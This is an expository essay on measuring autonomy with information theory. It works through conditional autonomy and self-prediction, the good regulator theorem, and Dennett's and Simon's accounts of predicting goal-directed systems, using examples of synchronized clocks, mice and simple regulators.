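# Predictability from outside and autonomy: why a system that models its environment well can look less autonomous

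## What autonomy means here and how information is measured

Autonomy, in the theory of living and artificial systems, is the degree to which a system, rather than its surroundings, determines its behaviour. It is hard to measure in systems that track their surroundings well, as an example with two clocks shows. Both are clockwork and stand in a closed room near a harbour, with no connection to the water. The first clock's hand goes round the dial in about twelve hours and twenty-five minutes, the average interval between high tides on many coasts. Someone set it at high tide, and (in an idealised harbour) it has kept step with the sea ever since. The second clock's hand goes round in three quarters of that time and keeps step with nothing outside. An observer on the quay knows how both clocks work, but knows only the state of the tide at the present moment. The observer can work out from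 the tide where the first hand points, but learns nothing from it about the position of the second.

Both clocks run entirely on their own mechanisms, and draining the harbour would not change how either one moves. But if we attribute to the environment whatever behaviour it predicts, we will attribute the first clock's movement to the tide, and only the second clock will count as having behaviour of its own. So it seems that the more accurately a system models its surroundings, the less autonomous it looks, even though the system does the modelling itself.

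### Self-determination and isolation

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, custom or law. In politics it means the right of a city or region to govern itself, and in ethics a person's capacity to direct their own life. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, covers human autonomy and discusses autonomous technology only where it relates to people. The sense that applies to the clocks involves no rights, reasons or will, and the system may be a bacterium, a robot or a colony of ants. Its opposite is heteronomy, in which something outside the system determines it.

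Autonomy in this thin sense has two requirements. The system's surroundings must not determine what it does, and the system itself must determine it. A machine that moves left or right by tossing a coin at every step meets only the first requirement, because neither its surroundings nor its own present state determines the next move. The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls an information-theoretic version of the first requirement "non-heteronomy". *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) calls the second "self-determination", meaning that the causes of a system's actions originate within the system.

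The first demand differs from a demand for isolation. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and organisms), distinguished several kinds of closure. In his scheme, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Closed System* reproduces, a system closed to energy is autark, a system closed to information is independent, and only a system closed to organization is autonomous. An island that relies on its own food and fuel is autark, even if it takes orders by radio. Organisms are open to matter and energy but largely closed in their organization. Krippendorff (1986), in *A Dictionary of Cybernetics*, holds that an autonomous system's organization can be explained in its own terms, without reference to outside events.

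That last clause is stronger than many later writers accept. In *What is Autonomy?*, Collier (2002) objects that early theories of autonomy closed the system off from information. He includes autopoiesis, the theory that a living system continually produces itself. For Collier, an autonomous system uses its own information to change itself and its surroundings in ways that favour survival. It can do this to a greater or lesser degree while remaining open to what happens around it. In the description of a research project titled *Autonomy*, Collier contrasts the active independence of organisms with the passive independence of rocks and planets, which are hard to disturb but do nothing to stay that way. He adds that some artefacts do govern themselves, though their self-governance originates outside them.

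Ohmura and colleagues likewise reject isolation as the test, since sensory information from outside affects many organisms. Their smallest example of a self-determining system has an outside cause that passes through a mechanism and produces an effect. The effect then alters two further variables, and the mechanism consists of those two variables. So the system changes the mechanism by which it responds, while the outside cause stays outside and goes on acting. (They require two variables because, on their argument, a mechanism that depends on a single variable cannot also be a cause acting back on that variable.)

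The two clocks are the same on all of these criteria. Neither takes in anything from the sea, so both are independent in Krippendorff's terms. Neither maintains or rebuilds its own mechanism, and a clockmaker organized both, so neither is autonomous in Krippendorff's sense or in Collier's. The clocks do not differ in where their movement comes from, so if a measure gives them different values, the difference must lie in how each clock relates to the tide.

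The opposing intuition, that a system predictable from outside is less autonomous, has some force. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) contrasts autonomous agents with planets, mountains and dead organisms. External forces push the latter about, and the same inputs generally produce the same outputs, whereas an agent can behave differently in the same conditions. The same work also describes a case that strains this contrast. A migrating bird lets air currents carry it most of the way and only occasionally intervenes with a small movement of the wing, yet it reaches another continent. Its interventions are so slight compared with the forces of the air that it is difficult to identify the bird statistically as the source of its own activity. The bird's case is milder than the tide clock's, because the air does push the bird, while the sea does not push the clock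 at all.

### Where the question comes from

The information-theoretic form of the question goes back to *Information and Closure in Systems Theory*, which Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost published in 2006 in the proceedings of a German workshop on artificial life. A system is informationally closed when information about its environment doesn't improve a prediction of its next state made from its present state. According to Biehl and Kanai's *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020), the 2006 paper mentioned that one form of closure might capture an abstract notion of modelling, whatever the system's internal structure and whether or not it contains explicit representations. A clock whose gears match the tide would be a candidate for this kind of modelling.

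The same four then turned to autonomy, first in a Santa Fe Institute working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues and then in the journal article *Autonomy* (2008). They were surprised to find hardly any quantitative measure of a concept that many disciplines treat as basic, and they tentatively proposed their own. Bertschinger (2009) adds a practical motive in a research summary with the same title. Engineers increasingly want technical systems to act autonomously, but it is largely unknown which properties a system needs for that. *Autonomy* (2008) starts by dividing the world into system and environment, but ends with doubts about that division and with a problem that its abstract describes as the attribution of control, or "the responsibility for observed effects". When system and environment influence each other, a correlation between them does not show which of the two produced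 it.

### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Information theory measures uncertainty by the number of yes-or-no questions that it would take, on average, to remove it. The unit is the bit, the answer to one such question whose two answers are equally likely. Four equally likely alternatives amount to two bits, and n of them to log₂ n bits. Where the alternatives are not equally likely, the uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy,

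H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since everyone knows the result in advance. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes in between, at about 0.47 bits.

Suppose now that Anna looks at a fair coin and reports the result over a bad telephone line, so that the listener hears the right answer nine times in ten. Before the call the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit, and after it 0.47 bits. The report has removed 0.53 bits, and this amount is the mutual information between coin and report:

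I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin provides as much information about the report as the report does about the coin. Mutual information alone therefore does not indicate the direction of causation.

Often the listener knows something else already, a third variable Z. What Y then adds is the conditional mutual information:

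I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditional mutual information can be smaller or larger than the plain mutual information. If Anna and Ben both see a fair coin and report it over perfect lines, Ben's report gives 1 bit to someone who has heard nothing, and no information to someone who has heard Anna. If Ben instead sees two fair coins and reports only whether they match, his report alone gives no information about the first coin, which is still as likely to be heads as tails. But it gives a full bit about the first coin to a listener who has seen the second.

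The chain rule connects these quantities. What two sources together reveal about X is what the first reveals, plus what the second adds once the listener knows the first, and the listener may take the sources in either order:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

With Anna and Ben on perfect lines, the total is 1 bit. A listener gets the whole bit from whichever of them is called first and nothing more from the other. Crediting all the information to Anna is therefore as correct as crediting it all to Ben. The same ambiguity arises when the two sources are a system's own present state and the state of its environment.

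### A system and an environment in steps

To apply this to a system, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use a simple picture. The system has a finite number of possible states, and so has the environment. S stands for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, and time moves in steps. One table lists, for every pair of present states, the probabilities of the system's next state, and a second table does the same for the environment. Each side may thus depend on its own present state and on that of the other. Given the present pair, earlier history makes no further difference, and the two next states come about independently:

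P(next S, next E | S, E) = P(next S | S, E) × P(next E | S, E).

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to software agents that learn by trial and error. It places an observation and a motor action between the agent and its environment, so the agent has access to the environment only through what it observes and affects it only through what it does.

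To describe the two clocks this way, suppose the tide has four states (low, rising, high, falling) and each step lasts a quarter of the tidal cycle. The first clock has four marks on its dial, the second has three, and each hand moves one mark per step. The tide makes no difference in the clocks' tables, and the clocks make no difference in the tide's table. The first clock stays in step with the tide because of when someone set it and because their periods are equal. Only four of the sixteen possible pairs of mark and tide ever occur. With the second clock, all twelve pairs occur equally often.

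The tables describe how the parts work, but computing entropies and mutual informations also requires knowing how often each pair of states occurs. Ingel and colleagues use the share of time that agent and environment spend in each pair over the long run, or estimate it by counting in a record. The resulting values therefore describe the system in a particular environment. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* states that the values of its own information measures depend on the task environment and are not intrinsic properties of the agent. If the tide clock were moved to a coast where the tides have a different period, its values would change even though its mechanism stayed the same.

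A further weakness of this picture is that it takes the boundary between system and environment as given. According to *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), autonomy is hard to quantify because an autonomous system has to make itself into a whole distinct from its environment while constantly interacting with it, and measures based on correlations between variables at different times have limited ability to distinguish the two. The boundary of a cell or an ant colony is much less obvious than that of a clock in a closed room.

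In this picture, both demands of autonomy can be measured as entropies. The environment leaves the system's next state open to the extent that H(next S|E), the uncertainty of an observer who knows only the environment, is large. The system determines its next state to the extent that H(next S|S,E), the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's present state, is small. Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives the conditional mutual information I(next S; S|E), called conditional autonomy, or A. In the table, the coin-tossing machine tosses a fair coin, and its state is its last move.

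| System | H(next S\|E), in bits | H(next S\|S,E), in bits | Difference, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second clock | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Coin-tossing machine | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tide clock and the coin-tossing machine both score zero, but for different reasons. The machine's current state doesn't help predict its next move. The clock's state perfectly predicts the next position of its hand, so the clock scores the full 2 bits on a rival measure called self-prediction (A*). But an observer who has looked at the tide already knows that position, so the clock's state adds no information.

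## How an accurate model makes a system predictable from outside

Unlike the tide clock, animals, firms and thermostats act on what they register about their surroundings, so an observer can use their goals to predict what they will do. *Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the left mousehole and cheese at the right one. We expect the mouse to go right, and we can predict this without any experience of mice in mazes or any knowledge of this mouse's training.

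### From the scene to the act

The prediction rests on four conditions:

1. The mouse's picture of the scene is accurate wherever it bears on the choice.
2. The mouse acts on that picture and takes the act that serves its goal best.
3. The observer knows the scene and the goal.
4. The observer can work out which act is best.

Here e is the scene, m is the mouse's model of it, g is the goal and a is the act. The second condition gives a = best(m, g), the act that serves g best if things are as m represents them. The first condition lets us replace m with e, so a = best(e, g). The mouse did all the looking and choosing, but the observer can work out the act from the scene and the goal alone. If the goal never changes, an observer who knows the scene has no uncertainty about the act, so H(a|e) = 0.

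The inference fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose an experimenter swaps the cat and the cheese at random between trials, so that an ordinary mouse goes left half the time. The mouse's choice then has an entropy of 1 bit, and seeing the scene removes all of the observer's uncertainty. If half of the mice seek out cats and the observer can't tell which ones, the full bit of uncertainty returns, even though every mouse sees the scene perfectly. It also returns if the mouse sees the scene perfectly but runs left or right at random, because an accurate model doesn't help an observer predict what the mouse will do unless it guides the mouse's actions.

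If a mouse always mistakes left for right, an observer who predicts its act from the scene and its goal will be wrong every time. But the act is still a fixed function of the scene, so H(a|e) is still zero, and an observer who kept a record of earlier trials would soon predict it without error. A low conditional entropy therefore doesn't prove that a system has an accurate model, or even that it has a goal, since the tide clock has none.

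### Simon's ant and Dennett's chess computer

Herbert Simon based a general account of artefacts on this kind of prediction. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon 1996, first published in 1969) separates a thing's inner environment (its substance and organization) from the outer environment in which it works. If the thing is well adapted to a goal, we can often predict its behaviour from the goal and the outer environment while assuming very little about the inner one. We expect animals in a snowy place to be white if they are often hostile to each other, rely on sight and have adapted, by natural selection or in some other way. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how its prices will respond to a sales tax. Simon also describes a motor that drives the bed of a planing machine back and forth. Lugs on the bed push a lever that reverses the motor, so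 the motor's movement over time depends on the distance between the lugs.

Simon's best-known example, from the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, is an ant walking home across a beach, climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round pebbles. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon hypothesizes that the ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that the complexity of its path largely reflects the complexity of the beach. He regards this as an empirical claim that can be tested by checking whether a few simple rules account for what the ant does. He extends the hypothesis to human thinking, but counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts.

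The hypothesis is about where the path's complexity comes from, not what produces the path. The ant moves its own legs, and a pebble causes a detour only because the ant has a rule for obstacles. But if we compare many ants with the same rules on many beaches, the beaches account for all the differences between the paths. Because the rules never vary, they have zero entropy and can't share information with anything. A fixed rule or goal therefore contributes nothing to a measure based only on how observed quantities vary together, however much it affects the system's behavior.

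Simon also describes when the inner environment becomes visible. If the planing machine had to reverse faster than its motor could manage, the motor's electrical and mechanical limits would begin to shape the machine's movement. A bridge in normal use is a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials when it is overloaded. A system may also adapt by ignoring most of its surroundings. A ship's chronometer has to keep time while the ship pitches, so an observer can predict the position of its hands exactly from the true time, without knowing anything about the waves. Which part of the environment an observer needs to know therefore depends on the system's goal.

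Dennett arrived at a similar method of prediction from the philosophy of mind. He distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, we trace causes through its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program, assuming nothing breaks. By 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in either of these ways, and an opponent could predict them better by asking which move was most rational given the rules, the aim of winning and the machine's information. Dennett calls this the intentional stance ("intentional" in the philosopher's sense of being about something, as beliefs and desires are).

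Dennett's observer has to know what information the system has, while Simon's looks at the outer environment itself. Both work from the same facts only if the system's information is true and covers what matters. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) connects the two approaches by having the observer credit the system with believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a lie. Dennett (1971) notes that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person didn't hear or see something, or wanted something else, and question their rationality last. On his view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. He therefore treats the predictability that seemed to count against the system's autonomy as a mark of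 having a mind.

### The good regulator theorem

Simon and Dennett describe a method that often works, while Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, tried to prove that successful control requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they consider a regulator meant to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light; the regulator consists of the variables in the hunter's brain; and the outcome is good if the shot hits the bird.

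Let s be the state of the regulated system, r the regulator's act and z the outcome, which s and r together determine. The probability of each s is given. A regulator is defined by the probabilities p(r|s) with which it performs each act in each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other regulator gives a lower outcome entropy H(z). They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its act as a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

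The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. We can then shift a little probability from one act to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal. Making two probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy, so the new regulator has a lower H(z) than the old one. But the old one was optimal, which is a contradiction. Hence all acts that an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one of them for each state and discard the rest without changing H(z), and what remains is a function from s to r. (Conant and Ashby also assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities.)

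The equation r = h(s) means the same as H(r|s) = 0. The theorem is therefore about predictability from outside, because if we know the state of the regulated system and the function h, we know what the simplest optimal regulator does.

In a small example, a disturbance d is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The regulator chooses r from the same three values, and the outcome is z = (d + r) mod 3, the remainder when d + r is divided by three. The target is z = 0. The disturbance passes through the system unchanged, so d serves as s. A perfect regulator chooses r = 0 when d = 0, r = 2 when d = 1, and r = 1 when d = 2. The table compares it with four other regulators.

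| Regulator | H(r), in bits | H(r\|d), in bits | H(z), in bits | Hits target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | always |
| Right 90% of the time, errors split evenly | 1.585 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 90% |
| Chooses at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 33% |
| Stuck at r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 33% |
| Always one step too far | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | never |

The perfect regulator's acts have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits for someone who hasn't seen the disturbance, and none for someone who has. The second regulator performs the right act with probability 0.9 and each wrong act with probability 0.05, so

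H(r|d) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.569 bits.

This regulator's outcome z has exactly the same entropy as its act has once the disturbance d is known. For a given d, each act leads to a different outcome, so the act and the outcome are equally uncertain. The errors also follow the same pattern for every d, so knowing d doesn't help to predict z. Any variation in this regulator's acts that can't be predicted from the disturbance is therefore error, and making the regulator harder to predict from the disturbance would also make it worse at its task.

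The perfect regulator, like the tide clock, has a conditional autonomy, A, of zero, because the disturbance fully determines its action. For the regulator that makes errors, knowing the disturbance leaves 0.569 bits of uncertainty about its action, but if those errors are pure chance, its A is also zero, like the coin-tossing machine's.

The last two rows show that the converse fails. A regulator stuck at one setting is perfectly predictable but useless. The regulator that always goes a step too far is also predictable, and its outcome is constant at z = 1, which is never the target. By Conant and Ashby's criterion, this regulator is optimal because H(z) = 0. They note that low entropy, small average deviation and staying within a set of good outcomes tend to occur together in practice, but that a mathematician can construct cases in which they do not.

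Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that wait for an error. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood cools. But if an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Only regulation from causes can, in principle, reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. It also lets an observer who can feel the cold air predict the cow's response.

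### Whether a good regulator contains a model

Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must form models of its environment. Their proof doesn't establish this, and they concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complex. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, makes a much stronger criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He points out that the regulator in the proof responds directly to the true state of the system, so it has perfect knowledge from the start. The proof also counts any regulator whose action is a function of that state as a "model", which would include a device that copies its input to its output, however complicated the system.

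Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator only some input data from which it could work out the state. The proof still works, and the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it had reconstructed the state and then ignored the data, though it need not do so internally. Next he allows data that leave the state uncertain, and replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, the average value of the outcome by the regulator's own standard. If two inputs support the same probabilities for the system's state, they pose the same decision problem, and a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way, so its act is a function of those probabilities. Wentworth is unsure whether this result also holds for minimum entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the work to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

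A rational system acts on the evidence it has, so an observer who knows the facts can predict its acts only so far as that evidence matches them. Suppose the regulator in the second row of the table sees the disturbance through a sensor that is right nine times in ten, and always cancels the value the sensor shows, which is the best it can do with such a sensor. An observer who sees the true disturbance is uncertain about the regulator's act by 0.569 bits, while one who reads the sensor can predict the act with certainty.

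Only Wentworth's last repair gives the regulator an internal structure that deserves to be called a model. Suppose a navigator takes bearings in the evening, has room for only a brief note, and learns the next morning which harbour to make for. If any two different estimates of the ship's position would call for different courses to at least one possible harbour, the note must preserve the whole estimate, and if space is scarce, it should contain nothing else. More generally, Wentworth proves that if information arrives in stages, storage is scarce, later information can set a sufficiently rich range of tasks, and the regulator performs all of them optimally, then what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the earlier data.

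Besides predicting an agent's actions from its environment and goals, an observer can sometimes infer the environment from the agent's goals and actions. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The better the agent performs and the longer the tasks it can handle, the more accurate this model must be.

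Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, no longer require simplicity and optimality, and instead change what counts as a model. They consider a deterministic agent coupled to a deterministic environment, with sensors that may not reveal everything. An observer decides which joint states of agent and environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty collection of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can use this collection to interpret the agent as having beliefs. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in the collection.

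Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these attributed beliefs meet three requirements. First, they must update consistently, so that after each act and sensor reading the new belief still includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. Second, at least one state of the agent must have a belief that isn't contradictory. Third, every belief must imply that the goal is currently satisfied. The proof matches these requirements, in order, to three properties of the collection: the pair never leaves it, it is non-empty, and it contains only good states.

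The two clocks fit this definition if we let the agent have no sensors and only one act. We call a joint state good if the hand of the first clock points to the actual tide. The four pairs that occur form a collection that clock and tide never leave, so in each position the clock correctly "believes" in exactly one state of the tide. With the second clock, any such collection must contain all twelve pairs, so we can only attribute to it the belief that the tide could be in any state. The theorem therefore distinguishes the clocks, though neither does anything to bring about or prevent the match.

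Virgo and his co-authors accept that a doorstop holding a door open is a good regulator by their definition, with a belief that never changes, but they advise against taking that belief seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with every clue. They also hold that a model depends on the observer as much as on the system, since the observer chooses where to draw the system's boundary, what to treat as its goal and how to interpret it as achieving that goal.

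The two theorems relate system and environment in opposite directions. Conant and Ashby's function maps the state of the regulated system to the regulator's act, which makes the regulator predictable from outside. Virgo and colleagues map each state of the agent to a set of possible states of the environment, and many different agent states may be compatible with the same environment. For example, someone who knows who committed the crime can't tell whom the detective suspects today. A system may therefore have a model in this weaker sense and still be hard to predict from the environment. It is predictable only if its model is accurate and specific and the observer can tell what the model contains.

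### What the observer still cannot predict

A system that has an accurate model and acts on it perfectly can still be unpredictable, for example when two acts are equally good. If the regulator in the example had six settings instead of three, with 3, 4 and 5 having the same effects as 0, 1 and 2, there would be two perfect responses to every disturbance. If it tossed a coin to choose between them, H(r|d) would be 1 bit and the outcome would still be perfect. Conant and Ashby's theorem excludes this kind of needless complexity. Because this bit is harmless, while the earlier 0.569 bits were error, the conditional entropy of the acts doesn't by itself measure how well a regulator works.

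If the regulator instead alternates between low and high settings, an observer who knows only the disturbance still has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next setting, but knowing the present setting now removes that uncertainty. Conditional autonomy rises to 1 bit with no loss of performance. In this example, a perfect regulator can have conditional autonomy only where the task leaves it a choice. Against an opponent who predicts its actions, a system may even do better by choosing at random.

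Private memory has a similar effect. A mouse that fell ill after eating this cheese last week may avoid it today, and an observer who sees only the cat and the cheese will predict wrongly. The mouse's model and choice are both sound, but the observer doesn't know about the illness, which is no longer visible in the scene. Simon's decision to count memory as part of the environment restores the prediction, but only because what the mouse has learned no longer counts as part of the system.

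Limited computation can also prevent an observer from predicting a system. Dennett lists three reasons why a prediction of the chess computer may fail: we may not know its goals or its information, these may not determine a single best move, or we may be worse than the machine at finding that move. In the last case, the observer has every relevant fact. If the program is deterministic, its state and the position determine its move, so the conditional entropy of the move given both is zero, even if nobody can work out the move in time. This is because entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after every consequence of the known facts has been worked out, however much computation that takes.

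An observer who can't foresee a system's acts may still foresee their result. With the perfect regulator in the table, an observer who knows it is perfect but hasn't seen the disturbance is certain that z will be 0 and has 1.585 bits of uncertainty about r. With a strong chess program, the observer can't foresee the moves for lack of computing power. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they had good reason to expect it to win.

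A spectator who can't predict a game-playing program's moves but still expects it to win is in a state called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about an intelligence greater than his own. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to every move the program might make before each turn, and a second player picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any single position, the spectator has the same expectations about both players' next moves, but expects the program to win and the random player to lose. A surprising move by the program suggests that it has found something the spectator missed, while a surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder. An observer with unlimited computing power would not make different forecasts for the two players, because it would be certain of the program's next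 move.

How well an observer can predict a system's acts also depends on the domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. His example, in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), is a powerful chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, an adult can work out the best play, and so can predict the draw and a perfect opponent's moves, except where two moves are equally good.

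## Two measures that credit the same regularity to different sides

The tide clock scores 2 bits on self-prediction (A*) and 0 bits on conditional autonomy (A), and both figures are correct. They follow from the chain rule if we replace Anna and Ben with the present states of the system and the environment, and the coin with the system's next state.

### Two ways to divide one total

Together, the present states of system and environment provide I(next S; S,E) bits about the system's next state. An observer who looks at the system first divides this total as follows:

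I(next S; S,E) = I(next S; S) + I(next S; E|S) = A* + nC.

A* is what the system's state reveals about its next state. The other term, nC, is the inflow, which is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state. An observer who looks at the environment first divides the same total differently:

I(next S; S,E) = I(next S; E) + I(next S; S|E) = I(next S; E) + A.

The two sums are equal, so

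A* + nC = A + I(next S; E).

When a system and its environment carry the same information about what the system will do next, the side that the observer considers first gets credit for it. A* considers the system first and includes everything it shares with the environment, whereas A considers the environment first and includes only what the system adds. The difference, A* − A, is the system's non-trivial informational closure (NTIC). It can be negative when the next state depends on a combination of the two sides, as in Ben's report on whether two coins match.

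### A clock that agrees with its environment

A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can diverge. The environment alternates between 0 and 1, and its first state is random. The system is a clock that also alternates between 0 and 1, driven only by its own mechanism. Someone sets the clock at the start so that it agrees with the environment with probability q. Neither ever misses a step, so a clock that agrees at the start agrees forever.

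Without any observations, the clock's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the clock's present state removes all of that uncertainty. A* is therefore 1 bit whatever q is, and the inflow is zero because knowing the environment's state as well removes no further uncertainty.

Now suppose the observer sees only the environment, which is at 0. The environment will be at 1 next, and so will the clock, with probability q. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy of q,

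h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

The clock's present state removes this uncertainty too, so A = h(q).

| q | A*, in bits | nC, in bits | A, in bits | I(next S; E), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, A* + nC and A + I(next S; E) each equal 1 bit. The clock's mechanism never changes, and the rows differ only in how carefully someone set the clock. Yet between the first row and the last, a whole bit of credit moves from the clock to the environment.

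A also falls when q drops below 0.5. A clock that always shows the opposite of the environment's value (q = 0) has an A of zero, because an observer who knows this can predict the clock by inverting that value. So A falls whenever the relation between system and environment becomes more dependable, even if the system is reliably wrong, like the mouse that always mistakes left for right.

The value q can describe a large batch of clocks, or an observer's uncertainty about one of them, but any single clock either always agrees with the environment or never does. Recording one clock for a long time and counting how often each combination occurs would therefore give A = 0, even if the clock came from a batch in which only half agreed. Ingel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their software agents. When they chose the starting states of agent and environment at random instead of fixing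 them, the values changed considerably, at least in the first half of training. They prefer fixed starting states because the aim is usually to measure behaviour, not the randomness of the start. If we follow them, A is zero for the clock at every q, even though the clock produces its rhythm unaided.

A system that only copies its environment also has an A of zero. Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step, and the system's next state is whatever the coin shows now. The system's present state is the result of the previous toss, which is independent of the current one, so A* = 0. Knowing the current toss removes the full bit of uncertainty about the next state, so nC = 1 and I(next S; E) = 1. Once the observer has seen the coin, the system's present state provides no further information about its next state, so A = 0.

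The copying system and the perfectly matched clock therefore have the same A and the same I(next S; E). A* and nC distinguish them, because the clock has an A* of 1 and an inflow of 0, while the copying system has an A* of 0 and an inflow of 1. An observer can predict both systems perfectly from the environment, but only the clock can also be predicted from its own state.

Another approach is to compare the two sides directly. The preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) treats a system as self-determining when it influences its next state more than its environment does. We could make a similar comparison for prediction by subtracting I(next S; E) from A*. By the identity above, the difference equals A − nC, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of which side to consider first. The difference is −1 bit for the copying system, 0.811 bits for the clock with q = 0.75, and zero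 for the perfectly matched clock. This measure therefore still gives the clock a lower score for matching its environment.

### When to use A and when to use A*

The 2008 article *Autonomy* proposes the measure A for systems that can't influence their environment at all, provided that the system and its environment don't interact synergetically, that is, in a way that neither determines alone. It proposes A* for systems with full control over their environment.

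The case for A is easiest to see with a follower, a system whose next state is always the opposite of the environment's present state. If the environment alternates, the follower alternates too, and from the second step on their states always match. The follower's present state predicts its next one perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. But the environment determines each of the follower's next states, and the follower would stop alternating if the environment did. Under A*, the follower gets credit for a regularity that it only passes on, whereas A is correctly zero.

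A fails when the system influences the environment. Suppose the system is an alternating clock that controls a lamp, its environment, and at each step the lamp shows the clock's state correctly with probability q. An observer who sees the lamp can usually infer the clock's state, so A is again h(q), with the values in the table. The clock scores 0.469 bits if the lamp is right nine times in ten and zero if the lamp is perfect, while A* stays at 1 bit however accurate the lamp is. Measured by A, a system therefore loses autonomy as it gains control over its surroundings. Ingel and colleagues make the same point about agents that drive their environment, showing that A decays as the agents' control increases.

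Ay and colleagues had already made both recommendations in their working paper. The journal article adds the condition about synergy and a "causal" version of the measure for cases where we know how the system and environment interact.

Comparing four mechanisms that produce the same record shows why such knowledge is needed. In each, the system and environment start with the same randomly chosen value, then alternate together between 0 and 1.

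| Mechanism | The system's next state is the opposite of | The environment's next state is the opposite of | Measure the 2008 article recommends | Its value, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate clocks | its own state | its own state | A | 0 |
| Environment leads | the environment's state | its own state | A | 0 |
| System leads | its own state | the system's state | A* | 1 |
| Each follows the other | the environment's state | the system's state | neither | – |

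All four have A* = 1, A = 0 and nC = 0, because these quantities depend only on how often each combination of states occurs. The recommended measure gives a sensible answer when one side leads. But to choose the measure, we must already know which side leads, and we can't determine that from the record.

Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle which measure to use for the two separate clocks. The system can't influence its environment, so the article's rule selects A, which is zero. In Ingel and colleagues' slightly different wording, the environment drives the system if the environment's next state depends only on its own present state, and the system drives the environment if the system's next state depends only on its own. A free-running clock in a free-running environment meets both conditions, so both measures are suitable, although they differ by one bit. The rules were evidently made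 for cases in which one side influences the other, and they don't cover two things that stay synchronized without any connection.

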